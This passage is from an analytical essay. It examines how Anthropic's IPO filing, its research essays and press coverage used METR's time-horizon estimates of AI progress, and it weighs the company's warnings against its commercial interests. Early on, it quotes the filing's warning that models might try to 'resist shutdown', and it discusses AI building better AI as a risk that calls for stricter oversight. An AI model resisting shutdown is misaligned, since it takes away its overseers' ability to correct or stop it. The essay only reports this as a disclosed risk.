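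Anthropic combined this promotion with long warnings. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, quote both its belief that abundant AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" and its warning that models might try to "resist shutdown". Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public. The number of pages is therefore poor evidence of unusual candour. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary engineering.

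thezvi's more important observation concerns what Anthropic calls "closing the loop", the use of AI to build better AI. He reads this as the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic treats much the same development as a danger that calls for stricter oversight. A measurement of AI-driven progress is therefore bound to interest both investors and safety reviewers, even if nobody intends it as an advertisement.

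Thirteen days before Anthropic sold its shares, METR published its estimate that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish responded in a public post, which ETV Bharat reprints, but cited no time horizon and gave no figure for the acceleration. He presented the speed of progress as a safety question, because it determines how quickly the risks grow, and said METR's work showed why outside evaluators are a good idea. NDTV notes that he is Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, so he had a professional reason to discuss the risk as well as an interest in the company's success.

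The conclusion most attractive to investors was published in full, while Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence. This could suggest marketing, but it is also consistent with Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, that the details could help competitors go faster. McCandlish says the work with METR began earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating, which makes it less likely that the company arranged the study for the sale. On the same day, METR also published the unwelcome finding that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

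Anthropic's share price doesn't settle the question, because there is no evidence that METR's findings moved it in either direction. The shares sold above the target range of $70 to $78, but FutureSearch also reports that the valuation discussed among prospective investors had fallen from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in October.

### Essays that warn and advertise

Anthropic has used METR's horizons more openly in its research and policy writing. In a passage from its study of agent autonomy, reprinted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic cites METR's December 2025 estimate that Opus 4.5 can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a human "nearly 5 hours". Anthropic compares this with the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn is the time the model works before it stops or a user interrupts it. Only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes, and the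 median is much shorter.

Anthropic adds that the two measures are not directly comparable. METR tests models without human interaction or real consequences, whereas in practice Claude pauses to ask for feedback. Anthropic also warns that the five-hour figure is not how long the model runs. Given these differences, the figures may not conflict. If a model works seven times as fast as a person, it can finish nearly five hours of human work in about 42 minutes.

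The passage is best described as research commentary with some promotional value. Anthropic included the success rate and warned against the most tempting misreading, which readers could also make of OpenAI's 24-hour figure. Anthropic did not use the horizon to rule out a danger or to rank Claude above a rival. Still, someone could read the contrast as advice to trust Claude with longer jobs, which would be good for sales.

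Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* is a harder case. It uses time horizons to argue that AI progress is fast. This is a better use of METR's data than quoting one model's estimate, because METR is more confident in the trend than in any single horizon. The recent part of the trend is less certain, though. In April, Lee wrote that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artifact, because METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models.

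Lee calculates that, if horizons keep doubling every six or seven months, models should complete week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. A regulator would treat those years as a deadline for safeguards, while an investor might treat them as a forecast of what Anthropic will be able to sell. Anthropic's public position is consistent with both readings. CBS News reports that the company warned earlier in the year that AI able to improve itself could come sooner than people are ready for, and thezvi identifies that capability as the company's business plan.

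A company can sincerely warn about a technology while building it. Anthropic can argue that others will build it anyway and that the public should know what is coming. A better test of a warning is whether the company gives something up because of it. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models, and ten days later Anthropic released Opus 5.5. According to thezvi, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will accept embedded evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

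Letting evaluators publish findings Anthropic dislikes is a real commitment, but a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Anthropic's defenders would say that slowing down on its own would mostly help its rivals. That may be true, but it also means that Anthropic's behaviour so far can't show how much it would give up to act on its own warning.

### How the press and commentators used the chart

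METR's chart probably did far more than any system card to make the time horizon famous. It puts models from competing developers on one scale, so readers can compare rival models, which developers mostly didn't do in their cards. Witkin reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have endlessly posted screenshots of it on X. He also quotes Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will be a big deal. Wang wrote this in a 2025 letter, not a launch document.

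Others use the chart to forecast danger. According to Witkin, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, called the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin objects that the chart can't support such predictions, but his objection is to the quality of the evidence and doesn't make the forecasts marketing.

Lee's article shows how a company can benefit from a figure it did not publish. He reported that Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The comparison was very favorable to Anthropic, and Lee thinks this result in particular encouraged the impression that progress was accelerating.

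Lee also explained why readers should be careful. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at about five hours, below GPT-5.2's estimate of roughly six. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20 hours. Lee found the interval by hovering over the model's dot on METR's web page, and a screenshot wouldn't include text that appears only on hover.

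METR is partly responsible for how the chart was received. On the messier half of its original tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that METR should have considered making this its main result, because those tasks are closer to real work. He thinks the benchmark would then have had much less impact. METR depends on donations, and a famous chart presumably helps to attract them. But METR published the messy-task results in the same paper, and when the Opus 4.6 estimate spread, its staff publicly urged people not to accept it without question.
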